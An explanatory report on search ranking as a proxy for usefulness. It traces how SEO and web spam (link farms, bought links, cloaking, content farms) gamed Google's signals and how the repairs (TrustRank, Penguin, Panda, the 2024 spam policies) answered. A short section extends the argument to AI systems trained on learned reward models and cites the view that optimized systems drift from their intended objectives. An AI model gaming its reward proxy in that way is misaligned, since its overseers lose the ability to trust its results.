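# Search Ranking and Search Engine Optimization: Can Repeated Correction Keep a Proxy on Target?

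## Ranking as a stand-in for relevance, and the argument from repeated correction

A search engine takes a short query and returns a list of web pages, with those most likely to help at the top. Google describes its engine as working in three stages. Programs called crawlers discover pages and download their text, images and video. Indexing software analyses what each page is about and stores the result in a database. When a query arrives, the engine finds matching pages in the database and orders them, taking account of factors such as the searcher's location and device. Google says it accepts no payment for crawling, indexing or ranking.

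Farooq (2019) points out in *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* that a search engine may find thousands of pages for a query, but users care about the top five or ten. A place near the top brings visitors and therefore money. So for more than two decades, people have worked to get pages there by whatever means the ranking rewards, and search companies have kept changing the ranking in response.

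### Why there has to be a proxy

The designers of a search engine want results that are relevant and useful to the searcher. Nobody can measure this target from the page alone, because usefulness depends on what the searcher meant by the query, what they already knew, and whether the page's advice worked when they tried it. The engine instead computes a ranking score from things it can observe and sorts results by that score. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target.

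A better search engine would probably still need a proxy, for three reasons that John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) give in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a review of failing proxies in fields from education to ecology. First, many goals can't be observed directly. Second, nobody can foresee every situation in which a measure will have to work. Third, anyone who must choose consistently between options has to rank them, which implies a single scale even when dozens of measurements feed into it. Search has all three problems, and the third is especially clear because a results page is a ranking. More computing power would improve the estimate of usefulness, but it would still be an estimate from evidence.

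The pieces of evidence are called ranking signals. Farooq sorts the classic ones into two groups, textual similarity between page and query and the page's general importance, which engines have estimated from the links pointing to it (as in PageRank, Google's original link-based score). A standard measure of textual similarity multiplies the share of a page's words that match a query term by the logarithm of the ratio of total documents to documents containing that term, so that rare words count for more. If "ipod" makes up 15 of a page's 30 words, and 10 documents out of 100 contain it, the page gets 0.5 × log(100/10), which is 0.5 with logarithms to base ten. Farooq notes that a page's author controls the share of matching words but not how many other documents contain the term.

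Search engine optimization, or SEO, means changing pages or their surroundings so that they rank higher, whether or not they become more useful. Some SEO helps everyone, such as giving a confusing site a clear structure. Web spam is SEO that uses pages or links made to mislead the search engine or its users. It dates back to the search engines of the 1990s. Efforts to remove it produce false positives, which are legitimate pages that the engine treats as abusive.

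### Goodhart's law, in four versions

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when somebody relies on it to control something. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. That version uses "target" for the proxy people aim at. In this report, the target is what the proxy stands for, so Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes the measure.

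*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which the law operates, and its set-up applies easily to search. Let G be a page's true usefulness for a query and M its ranking score. The search company cannot see G, so it shows the pages whose M exceeds some cutoff.

The *regressional* version occurs even when nobody manipulates the ranking. Suppose a page's score M is its usefulness G plus random noise. Pages with very high scores will tend to be both good and lucky. For example, two equally sound guides to bicycle repair can differ in score because a newspaper happened to link to one of them. If usefulness and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a page scoring 3 has an expected usefulness of only 1.5. If the noise has three times the variance of usefulness, the expected usefulness falls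 to 0.75. The top results are still better than average, but not as good as they look. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In the *extremal* version, selection reaches extreme values where the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary pages, those that mention "sourdough" more often may well be more about baking sourdough, but the page that mentions it most often is probably a wholesaler's stock list. Sometimes the relationship fails because the formula is too simple for the range it now has to cover. In other cases, the formula was right for ordinary pages, but extreme pages are produced differently.

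The *causal* version arises when the measurer's intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a developer who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they change the wind. A search engine that ranks by links can have a similar effect. Searchers mostly see the top results, and some who run websites link to what they found. After a while, the top pages have many links partly because they were at the top. Links then carry less information than before, even though the engineers may have understood what a link meant when they started.

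Finally, the *adversarial* version involves other people with goals of their own, and it can arise in two ways. First, a fraudster who already wanted victims may learn how an engine ranks pages and choose ones that will pass the cutoff. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this case, the quantity the outsider selects for is uncorrelated with the outsider's real goal across all possible states, and becomes correlated with it only among the states that the cutoff admits. For example, a thousand junk links don't help a shop until an engine counts links. Second, the measurer's incentive can create the motive. John and colleagues recount how French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails in 1902, which led some residents to start breeding rats. Similarly, a shopkeeper who had never thought about links may start buying them because rankings bring customers.

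SEO is mainly adversarial, because site owners have their own interests, and causal, because they find something that moves the score and change it. (The two labels overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the bounty-hunter's trick as a form of causal manipulation, carried out by someone other than the measurer.) John and colleagues diagram the same causal structure. For a site about kettles, testing descaling methods on real kettles makes the page more useful but may not affect any ranking signal. A title that states plainly what the page covers helps both the reader and the ranking, while buying links helps only the ranking. Once high rankings bring in money, site owners tend to shift effort toward actions like buying links, possibly at the expense of testing, and John and colleagues observe that such actions often seem to take fewer resources. They also hypothesize that the more complicated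 the system, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal, but they say this still needs rigorous testing.

Random noise doesn't change in response to being measured, so engineers can reduce it with more data or better signals. But site owners notice the repair and change their pages. In *A Bully By Any Other Name*, Jeremy Kun (2011) called PageRank an honest algorithm because it ranks pages properly only while they aren't competing for rank. He reported 129 million Google results for services offering to boost a page's rank. That figure counts search results rather than firms, but it shows that pages were already competing.

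Paul Haahr, a veteran Google search engineer, described the problem in much the same way in tweets collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2021). Once outsiders know that an engine uses links, he wrote, they have a reason to create links that exist only for search engines. He expected the same of any signal that an optimization community comes to understand. In his view, intent hardly matters, since the behaviour appears because the ranking rewards it. He also thought the damage would be worse the further the gamed use of a signal is from what the signal originally indicated. With purchased links that distance is large, because a link was originally a sign of good reputation.

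### Measuring the damage

The tracking gap is the usefulness a searcher loses because the engine orders results by the proxy instead of the target. An invented example shows how it works.

Someone searches for how to descale a kettle, and an all-knowing judge rates every page on the web for usefulness from 0 to 10. The ten best pages average 8.0. The engine misses a 9 and an 8 and shows a 6 and a 5 instead, so its results average 7.4. Then four pages, each rated 1, get into the results by gaming the engine's ranking score, and they push out an 8, two 7s and the 6. The engineers notice and revise the score. Three of the gamed pages drop out and the 8 and the 7s return, but the revision also misclassifies a 9 as spam, and the 6 returns in its place.

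| Stage | Usefulness of the ten results | Average | Tracking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered by the target | 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Before gaming | 10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 5 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| After gaming | 10, 9, 8, 7, 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| After repair | 10, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 5, 1 | 6.6 | 1.4 |

The gap was there before anyone cheated. Repair closed most of the new damage without restoring the starting point, and part of what remained was damage done by the repair. The figures are generous to the engineers in one respect: they assume a judge who knows the true ratings. Real engineers have no such judge, and have to estimate the gap with proxies of their own. (The average also treats all ten places alike, although a bad first result costs more than a bad tenth.)

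In the correction loop, people exploit the proxy, somebody notices, the engineers revise it, and people look for the next exploit. Daphne Keller, formerly a lawyer for Google Search, described how this affects businesses in the exchange that Haahr was answering. She said platforms reward a behaviour until businesses get too good at it, and then punish it. One way to revise the proxy is to drop a signal. Engines have largely stopped reading the meta tag, a descriptive field in a page's code, because spammers filled it with junk, according to Farooq. Engineers can also change how signals combine. *Beyond Optimization by Proxy*, an essay on ways around the problem, includes a suggestion to multiply measures instead of adding them, which makes inflating a single signal much less effective. A page with signals of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 beats a page with 3, 3 and 3 on the sum, by 10.2 to 9, but loses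 on the product, by 0.1 to 27.

The correction loop offers a proxy whose failures stay bounded. When the proxy and the target diverge, somebody closes the gap before it grows too wide or lasts too long. A proxy that never failed would be one that nobody could raise without also serving the target. Biologists think some animal signals are like this, impossible to fake because the trait being advertised directly produces them. No search signal mentioned so far comes close.

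Both the width of the gap and its duration matter. With the gaps from the table, if the exploited state lasts two months of the year and the repaired state ten, the average gap is (2 × 3.0 + 10 × 1.4) / 12, or about 1.7. If the durations are reversed, the average is about 2.7, even though the exploit and the repair are the same. A bound on the average gap is also weaker than a bound on the worst gap. The average is the natural measure for most searches, since someone looking up how to descale a kettle can put up with a bad week of results, but not where one bad episode does lasting harm.

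### The argument from repeated correction

A fairly optimistic argument about Goodhart's law is available here. It can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. People have optimized heavily against search ranking for over two decades.
2. Results stayed close enough to relevance to be useful.
3. Repeated correction is the reason.
4. The conditions that made correction work hold, or can be made to hold, for AI systems trained on proxies.

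Therefore, optimization need not break a proxy that somebody keeps correcting.

The first two premises are historical claims, one about pressure and the other about the size of the tracking gap. The third is a causal claim, and it could be false even if the second is true, for example if most queries were never worth a spammer's time. The fourth extends the argument beyond search, to cases such as a language model trained to score well on a learned reward model (a network that predicts human ratings). The conclusion is only about what can happen under correction, so it gives no assurance about a proxy that people set up and then leave alone.

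This argument is a reconstruction, since its parts have defenders but none of the authors discussed here puts them together. Haahr describes the loop but draws no lesson for AI. John and colleagues come closest to the general principle. They hold that pressure toward failure does not guarantee failure, that divergence is often only partial, and that some proxies stay informative even as everyone's scores inflate. They also argue that a proxy diverges less when whoever relies on it is also under selection pressure, and more when there are few constraints, as in some human institutions. A search company that loses users when its results get worse seems to fit the first case. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* differs from both camps. It agrees that something goes wrong in familiar cases of proxy-chasing but finds it less clear what the problem is.

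The opposing view is easier to find in print. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system will deviate systematically from its intended objective however well its designers specify it, because approximation, estimation and optimization all introduce error. It also argues that designers cannot in practice translate their intent perfectly into a formal objective. Its most relevant claim for search is that without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can tell which ones will collapse under strong optimization. A defender of the argument from correction can accept nearly all of this. Correction does not require anyone to know in advance where a proxy will break, but someone must notice the break while it can still be repaired.

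## Links as votes, and the farms built to inflate them

The words on a page are weak evidence of its quality because the page's owner writes them. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 description of Google's Stanford prototype, Brin and Page complained that junk was burying useful results. They reported that in November 1997 only one of the top four commercial search engines returned its own page in the first ten results when users searched for its name. Their remedy was to give weight to the links other people had made to a page, because the page's owner did not control them.

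### Why a link was good evidence

Before search engines counted links, people made them mostly for their readers. Someone who linked to a guide to bicycle repair had usually read it, and a bad recommendation reflected on them. Yahoo's homepage was then the front of a directory that people edited by hand. Brin and Page argued that even a page whose only link came from there was generally worth a look, because Yahoo would probably not have linked to a poor or broken page.

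PageRank turns this idea into a score, and makes links from important pages count for more. Let n be the number of pages on the web and c a damping factor, usually 0.85. The score of page i is

p(i) = c × Σ p(j)/out(j) + (1 − c)/n

where the sum runs over every page j that links to i, and out(j) is the number of links on page j. In words, each page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page on the web also receives the same small baseline. The definition is circular, since each score depends on other scores, so a computer starts from a guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle. Brin and Page could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation. (They wrote the baseline without dividing by n, which makes every score n times larger and leaves the order unchanged.)

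They also explained the score in terms of a surfer who keeps clicking on random links and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there.

If every page has at least one outgoing link, the average score is 1/n. An average page with ten links passes 0.085/n through each of them. A page with 1,000 times the average score and 50 links passes 17/n through each, which is 200 times as much.

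*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), a companion report, presented the method as an objective and mechanical way of measuring the "human interest and attention" that pages receive. That was a fair description while links came from human interest. But the formula has a weakness, because it gives every page a baseline score of 0.15/n even if nobody finds the page worthwhile. The page can pass most of that score on through its links, so anyone who can create pages can create votes.

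### What a link farm gains

PageRank at first had a reputation for resisting spam. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen recall in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004) that people expected limited local changes to have little effect on the score because it depends on the whole web. The actual effect can be calculated algebraically.

A link farm is a set of pages built to link to a target page and raise its score. (The target page is just the page the spammer wants people to find. It has nothing to do with the target that a proxy stands for.) Suppose k boosting pages each link only to the target page, and the target page links back to all of them and nowhere else. Let x be the score of the target page, y the score of each boosting page, and λ the score that reaches the target page through links from outside, after damping. PageRank's formula then gives

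y = cx/k + (1 − c)/n

x = λ + cky + (1 − c)/n

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x = λ + c²x + (1 − c)(1 + ck)/n. Since 1 − c² equals (1 − c)(1 + c), this simplifies to

x = λ/(1 − c²) + (1 + ck)/((1 + c)n)

With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the second term is 851/1.85 divided by n, or 460 times the score of an average page. Each extra boosting page adds about 0.46 of an average score. In the first term, the farm also multiplies the score arriving from outside by 1/0.2775, or about 3.6. This happens because score that leaves the target page returns two steps later multiplied by c², then repeats the loop, and 1 + c² + c⁴ + … adds up to 1/(1 − c²).

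Without outside links, the farm's 1,001 pages hold a combined score of 1,001/n, or one average share per page. The farm's links only redistribute this score, giving the target page 460 shares and leaving each boosting page with 0.54. The problem is that the spammer chooses how many pages the farm has, and therefore how many shares it holds.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, derive an equivalent formula. Their multiple is c/(1 − c²), about 3.1, because they count outside score before damping. They also prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target page a higher score, provided the spammer can't influence how much score arrives from outside.

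Spammers can do better by cooperating. Suppose two farms each have 1,000 boosting pages. If their target pages link to each other and drop their links to the boosting pages, the researchers' formula gives each target page a score of 851/n instead of 460/n. The total score across both farms stays the same, but the boosting pages, which don't need to rank well, fall to the minimum. In an example with ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 boosting pages, linking every target page to every other raised all ten target pages' scores, with the smallest farm's rising most. Linking the target pages in a ring made the largest farm worse off, which the researchers note might lead its owner to leave or charge the others.

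Scores on the web are very unequal, so even a page with 460 times the average may not rank near the top. Gyöngyi and colleagues ranked the 31 million sites in the AltaVista search engine's August 2003 index by PageRank and divided the list into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total score. The top bucket contained 86 sites and the second 665. Sites in the second bucket therefore averaged about 2,300 times the overall average, and by the farm formula a spammer would need roughly 5,000 boosting sites to match them. That isn't many, because the study counted each host name as a separate site and one machine can serve thousands of host names. Almost 20% of the sites they sampled from the second bucket were spam. The share peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth buckets, which they took to be about as high in the ranking as average spammers could get.

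### Taking away the baseline

The original description of PageRank already contained a repair. Brin and Page suggested giving the baseline to only one page or a chosen group, which they thought could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, develops that idea. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Human experts vet a small set of seed sites, and the whole baseline goes to the seeds they approve. Trust then flows outward through links, shrinking at every step.

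To find seeds from which links led to as much of the web as possible, the researchers ranked sites by running PageRank with every link reversed. The top of the list was full of spam, because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of links. The researchers took the first 25,000 sites, removed those not listed in any major web directory, and inspected 1,250 of the remaining 7,900 or so by hand. They kept 178, all run by an identifiable institution or company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

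To test the method, they examined 1,000 other sites, 50 from each PageRank bucket. Of these, 748 were usable, including 135 that were spam. The top five TrustRank buckets contained virtually no spam, and spam from the second PageRank bucket fell by seven buckets on average. These results are good, but the test had two weaknesses. One of the researchers judged all the sites himself, after learning from professional spam hunters, because the team could not find a professional with time to do it. More importantly, the spam dated from 2003 and had been built to beat PageRank, so the test did not show how well TrustRank would work against spam built to beat TrustRank.

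The farm equations give part of the answer. Remove the baseline from every page in the farm, and they become

y = cx/k

x = λ + cky = λ + c²x

so x = λ/(1 − c²). The number of boosting pages has dropped out entirely, but the multiple of 3.6 on outside links is still there. The table shows this for a target page with a single outside link, from the page described earlier that passes on 17/n. Scores are in multiples of 1/n, and the outside contribution is held fixed for comparison.

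| Boosting pages | PageRank due to the farm | PageRank due to the outside link | Score with no baseline in the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 61 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 460 | 61 | 61 |
| 100,000 | 45,946 | 61 | 61 |

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe how an engine can expose a farm by computing PageRank twice, the second time giving a baseline score only to known good pages, and looking for sites that lose most of their score. The farm with 1,000 boosting pages in the table would lose 88%. In the AltaVista data, this method flagged about 25,000 sites. Around 95% of them were the target pages of very large farms, which implies about 1,250 mistakes.

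Other detectors use the farm's link structure. Machine-made farms often contain unusually many pages with exactly the same number of links, and target pages in alliances have much higher scores than links from outside the alliance would give them. But a group of bloggers who often cite each other can look similar. The structures that raise scores the most are also the easiest to recognize, so spammers have a reason to build irregular farms that score somewhat lower but are harder to detect.

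### Bought links and expired domains

Under plain PageRank, the outside link in the table is worth about 133 boosting pages, so a spammer can compare the price of the link with the cost of making that many pages. If the farm's pages get no baseline score, no number of boosting pages can replace the link, and the spammer needs a link from a page that already receives trust.

The obvious way to get a link from a good site is to buy one. The seller's site is real, people link to it for good reasons, and its structure may not look odd. The only thing wrong with the link is the seller's reason for making it, which the engine cannot observe. A single link from a good page can also lift a bad page above good ones. In the seven-page web that Gyöngyi and colleagues use to illustrate TrustRank, a bad page with one such link scores 0.13, while one good page scores 0.12 and another, which no page links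 to, scores zero.

An expired domain can provide trusted links without anyone agreeing to vouch for its new owner. When a domain lapses, other sites often leave their old links in place, and Farooq describes spammers buying such domains to inherit those links. People made the links honestly, but the site they were recommending no longer exists. Some search engines made these purchases more attractive by treating a domain's age as a good sign, on the theory that spam sites don't last long.

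Farooq and the TrustRank researchers both describe spammers who get links without paying for them, by posting links on unmoderated message boards and by publishing useful material with hidden links to spam so that honest people will link to it. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) examined web addresses that attackers had hijacked through abandoned cloud resources. About 75% of the pages it sampled from these addresses contained some form of search manipulation, and some attackers built networks of links across the addresses to exploit their owners' reputations.

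Genuine votes can also mislead. Google's prototype treated the text of a link as a description of the page it pointed to, often a better one than the page's own. Many site owners could therefore make a politician's page rank for an insulting phrase by agreeing to use that phrase in their links to it. Farooq recounts that by 2006 a search for "miserable failure" brought up pages associated with George W. Bush and Michael Moore. Vetting seed sites offers little protection against this, since the links may come from respectable sites.

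### Penguin, from demotion to discounting

Google's best-known action against link spam was the April 2012 change that became known as Penguin. *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) announced that Google would lower the rankings of sites it believed were breaking its quality guidelines through link schemes or keyword stuffing. The announcement gave an example of a page with garbled text and links unrelated to the surrounding content, but said that most affected sites were less blatant. Google declined to name the signals involved, to avoid helping people game the results.

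The change affected about 3.1% of English queries enough that a regular user might notice. The figure was roughly 3% for German, Chinese and Arabic, and 5% for Polish, where spam was heavier. Panda, Google's earlier change aimed at site quality, had initially affected about 12% of queries. Cutts (2013) reported in *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* that an updated version affected 2.3% of English queries in the United States and was the fourth Penguin-related launch in about a year.

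These percentages measure the share of queries whose results visibly changed, so a query where Penguin removed a good page by mistake counts as much as one where it removed a link farm. They also don't estimate how many results link spam had spoiled, because Google was already acting against spam before Penguin. They do show that Google kept revising this repair.

Early versions of Penguin lowered the ranking of a whole site, and Google refreshed the list of affected sites only from time to time, so a site could remain demoted until the next refresh even after its owner cleaned it up. This delay is an example of the tracking gap, because a demotion could last long after it stopped being justified. Demotion also gave people a way to harm a rival by pointing bad links at its site, which is one reason Google created a tool for disavowing links.

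Google's *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016) announced that Penguin would now update continuously, as Google revisited pages. Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time* welcomed this as the end of long delays. Google also said that Penguin now "devalues spam" instead of affecting the ranking of the whole site. This is often described as ignoring bad links, and Google's later documentation comes close to that. According to the passage quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2026), when Google's systems remove the effects of spammy links, a site loses any benefit from those links and cannot get it back.

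The newer approach of discounting links is gentler on sites that Google misjudges, but it probably deters less. A buyer whose links are discounted loses only the purchase price and whatever ranking the links had added, whereas demotion could also take away traffic the site had earned honestly.

### What links count for in 2025 and 2026

Google does not publish the weight it gives to links, so it has to be inferred. Its documentation still treats links as able to improve rankings, which would make little sense if they counted for nothing. But links are now one of many signals, and in a 2016 announcement Google already put the total above 200. *Fully personalized PageRank and algebraic methods to distribute a random walker* (2025) mentions in passing that Google moved on to modified versions of PageRank with link spam filters and machine learning. That fits the public record, although it comes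 from outside mathematicians and not from inside the company.

Google's last announced update specifically against link spam began in December 2022. Search Engine Roundtable lists seven general spam updates between then and June 2026, and reports that the latest did not target link spam. Perhaps links matter less than they did, and so link spam does too. Or Google's automated systems, which run all the time, may now handle link spam without a named update. The list of updates isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

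People still build link farms. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) calls link spam probably the most common forbidden SEO tactic. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025) mapped the links of the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites, and found what looked like farming: clusters of sites that all linked to one another, and smaller sites that seemed to exist to boost a few larger ones. This shows that somebody thinks such links are worth making, but not that Google rewards them.

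The repairs added a requirement rather than restoring the link as it was in 1998. A link now has to come from a source the engine has other grounds to trust, which is harder to arrange than making a thousand pages. Honest newcomers have to meet this requirement too. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites in the TrustRank data had no incoming links, and they scored zero unless they were seeds. Sites that do have trusted links may have got them through merit, money or an inherited web address. How well such links still indicate usefulness depends on whether earning one remains easier than buying one.

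## Content quality signals, from keyword stuffing to mass-produced pages

Search engines turned to links because site owners control the words on their own pages, but engines still need those words to tell what a page is about. A page with many links is a poor answer to a question about descaling kettles if it covers something else. So engineers also built signals from page content, and site owners learned to exploit those too.

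### Counting words

If an engine rewards pages for containing the words in a query, the easiest way to rank higher is to repeat those words. Google calls this keyword stuffing, and defines it as filling a page with keywords or numbers to try to manipulate its ranking. Stuffed text is unpleasant to read, so some spammers hid it. Matt Cutts, then head of Google's web spam team, gave WNYC Studios the example of white text on a white background. Cloaking goes further by showing the crawler a different page from the one visitors get, so the engine scores text that visitors don't see.

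A better formula can remove most of the gain from repetition. Google's traditional ranking was in the style of Okapi BM25, a standard relevance formula, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes from the antitrust case over Google Search. In BM25, a query word that appears f times on a page of average length contributes in proportion to

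f(k + 1)/(f + k)

where k is a constant, often about 1.2. One mention is then worth 1, five are worth 1.77 and fifty are worth 2.15. No number of mentions can reach 2.2. Under a plain count, fifty mentions would be worth fifty times as much as one.

The formula doesn't help against cloaking, because it would score the page shown to the crawler instead of the one shown to visitors. The engine has to find out what an ordinary visitor sees and compare the two. Hidden text is harder to judge because it has legitimate uses. Google's policy allows expandable menus, slideshows, and text meant only for screen readers. An engine that penalized all hidden text would produce many false positives, including sites that added the text for blind readers.

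All these repairs check whether a page is about what it appears to be about. A page can be useless even if it mentions its subject a sensible number of times and shows everyone the same text.

### Content farms and Panda

By about 2008, companies were publishing such pages in bulk. These content farms paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), another exhibit from the same case. If each visit to a page earned one cent from advertising, a 50-cent article would pay for itself after 50 visits. According to the notes of the call with Nayak, Google had been judging quality partly by how many other pages linked to a page, and the farms forced its engineers to develop new signals. Kim started a page quality team.

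Google's best-known response was Panda, which it launched in the United States in February 2011. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) said Panda noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Google intended the change to lower the rankings of sites that added little value, copied from others or weren't very useful.

These faults are easy to describe but hard to measure. In May 2011, Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* listed 23 questions that Google engineers asked themselves when writing quality algorithms. They included whether a reader would trust the article or give the site their credit card number, and whether the site had overlapping articles on the same topic with slightly different keywords. People can answer such questions about a single page, but there are far too many pages for people to assess them all.

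A classifier can extend a small number of human answers to the rest of the web. Google hasn't published Panda's full design, but a patent it filed in 2008 describes a method of this kind. *Might Quality Ratings Influence Web Page Rankings?* explains that human raters score pages from sample sites from 1 to 5, and the scores for each site are combined. Software then fits a model that predicts the ratings from measured features of those sites, and applies it to sites that nobody has rated. The article says the patent doesn't explain exactly how Panda works, but the notes of the call with Kim describe Google building most of its signals in a similar way, by running a regression on data that include page content, clicks and raters' labels.

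If Panda worked like this, it ranked sites partly by a prediction of what raters would think of them. The score could then fail to reflect what searchers find useful, either because the raters misjudged it or because the model predicted the raters' opinions incorrectly.

Panda also evaluated whole sites, and Google warned that poor content on one part of a site could lower the rankings of the rest. This can remove the incentive to add low-quality pages. Suppose a site has 100 good pages that each bring in 100 visits a month, or 10,000 in total. Its owner adds 10,000 low-quality pages that bring in one visit each, which doubles the traffic. If the engine cuts visits to only the new pages by 60%, the site still gets 14,000 visits and the owner has gained. If it cuts visits to the whole site by 60%, the total falls to 8,000, which is less than the site had before the pages were added.

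This deterrent also hurts the 100 good pages, which lose 60% of their visitors without having become any worse. It is weaker against a farm that has no good pages to lose. Search Engine Land's *Lookback* (2024) notes that Panda reduced traffic to some legitimate publishers as well as content farms.

Google offered one piece of outside evidence that the classifier worked. A week before the launch, it had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Panda didn't use the extension's data, but it addressed 84% of the several dozen sites people blocked most. Google called this "strong independent confirmation" of the benefit to users. The overlap is decent evidence that Panda caught sites people disliked, but it doesn't show how many sites they liked were caught too, since a change that demoted every site would have scored 100%.

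The check didn't stay independent for long. In April, Singhal (2011), a senior Google engineer, announced that Google was extending Panda to all English-language users and starting to use data on blocked sites in some high-confidence cases. The new signals affected about 2% of American queries. They may well have improved the results, but any agreement between the ranking and the blocked sites was now partly due to the ranking using that data. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported in August that Panda typically affected 6–9% of queries in other languages.

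### The helpful content system

Google later made Panda part of its core ranking systems. In August 2022 it introduced another site-wide classifier, the helpful content system, for searches in English. Google (2022) described it as an automated machine-learning model that identified content with little value to searchers. If a site had a relatively high amount of such content, all its pages became less likely to rank well, even the good ones. The signal was weighted, so the effect could be stronger on sites with more unhelpful content. A good page on such a site could still rank well if other signals supported it.

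The advice that came with it was much like the advice of 2011, when Google had asked whether a site chose topics by guessing what might rank well. Google now asked whether a site was covering many topics in the hope that something would rank. It also added questions about "extensive automation" and about whether authors were writing to a particular length because they had heard that Google preferred it. Google said it had no such preference, so some site owners were evidently optimizing for a signal that didn't exist.

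A site that removed its unhelpful pages could remain under the classification for months, until the system determined that they hadn't come back. This delay makes it harder for owners to escape the classification by deleting pages temporarily, but it also delays recovery for owners who remove them for good. In 2011, Google suggested that moving poor pages to a different domain could help the rest of a site, but Search Engine Roundtable reported in 2022 that moving them to a subfolder or subdomain might not work.

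The helpful content system lasted about a year and a half as a separate system. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced that Google no longer used a single signal or system to identify helpful content, because several of its core ranking systems now did so. Core updates are broad revisions of these systems that Google announces, and this one took 45 days to roll out.

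Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) predicted that the update and earlier work since 2022 would together reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 40%. When the rollout ended in April, Google raised the figure to 45%.

This is Google's most direct claim about how much a repair improved quality, but it comes from Google's own evaluations, and the announcement doesn't define low quality or give a starting level. A 45% reduction would leave 5.5 low-quality results in every 100 if there had been 10 before, but 1.1 if there had been 2. The tracking gap also depends on what replaced the removed pages and how many good pages disappeared with them. Researchers in Leipzig and Weimar who followed searches for product reviews for a year found that the effects of updates were mostly short-lived.

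### Three abuses named in 2024

Google added three practices to its spam policies at the same time as the March 2024 core update.

*Scaled content abuse* means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. Google broadened an older policy on automatically generated content to cover it, because Google could no longer always tell whether a page came from software, people or both. Under the new wording, a thousand worthless pages are spam even if people wrote them by hand, and using generative AI to write a useful page is allowed.

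*Expired domain abuse* is buying a lapsed domain and filling it with low-value content to benefit from the domain's old reputation. Google's example is casino content on a domain that once belonged to a medical site. Spammers had been doing this for years before Google had a policy against it. Google allows people to start a new, useful site on an old domain.

*Site reputation abuse* is the use of a respected site's ranking signals to promote someone else's pages. A company might publish payday loan reviews on a trusted educational site. The host keeps its domain and its good pages but lets the other company benefit from its reputation. Google gave site owners two months to prepare before enforcing its policy against this practice.

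Buying or renting a reputation makes sense when an engine judges sites as well as pages. The notes of the call with Kim describe Google's page quality score as largely static and mostly related to the site, not the query. A new page on a good site can therefore start with an advantage that its author did nothing to earn. Site-wide scores discourage owners from filling good sites with cheap pages, but they also make good sites worth borrowing. (Google says that its core systems work mainly at the level of the page, with some site-wide signals.)

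Google soon had to revise its definition of site reputation abuse. The March 2024 version applied to third-party pages published with little or no oversight by the host, so a host could defend itself by pointing to its oversight. Google first added an explanation of close oversight to the policy, in a revision that Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies* covered, and warned that trying to get around its spam policies could also lower a site's ranking. In November, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) dropped the oversight condition. Publishing third-party pages to exploit the host's ranking signals now counted as abuse regardless of the host's oversight, and Google said it didn't simply accept a site's claims about how the content was produced.

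All three definitions depend on purpose, which a search engine can't observe. It has to infer purpose from other proxies, such as the number of pages, how similar they are and whether a domain has changed its subject. A site with an honest reason to publish ten thousand similar pages, such as a bus company with a timetable for every stop, can look like a spammer.

### The updates of 2026

A spam update is an announced improvement to Google's automated detection of web spam. Google completed four spam updates and three core updates in 2026, and announced another core update for December. Search Engine Roundtable keeps lists of both core updates (2026) and spam updates (2026).

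| Update | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| March spam update | March 24 | March 25 |
| March core update | March 27 | April 8 |
| May core update | May 21 | June 2 |
| June spam update | June 24 | June 26 |
| August spam update | August 18 | August 21 |
| September spam update | September 24 | October 8 |
| November core update | November 10 | November 24 |
| December core update | Announced November 24 for December | |

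Google said much less about these updates than about Panda. It declined to tell Search Engine Roundtable what share of queries the September update affected, and it described the November update only as a regular one meant to surface relevant, satisfying content. Search Engine Journal's *Date* (2026), a column about how little such announcements contain, points out that Google makes thousands of changes to Search a year and announced about ten a year when it last gave a count, so the table is a poor measure of how much repair work took place.

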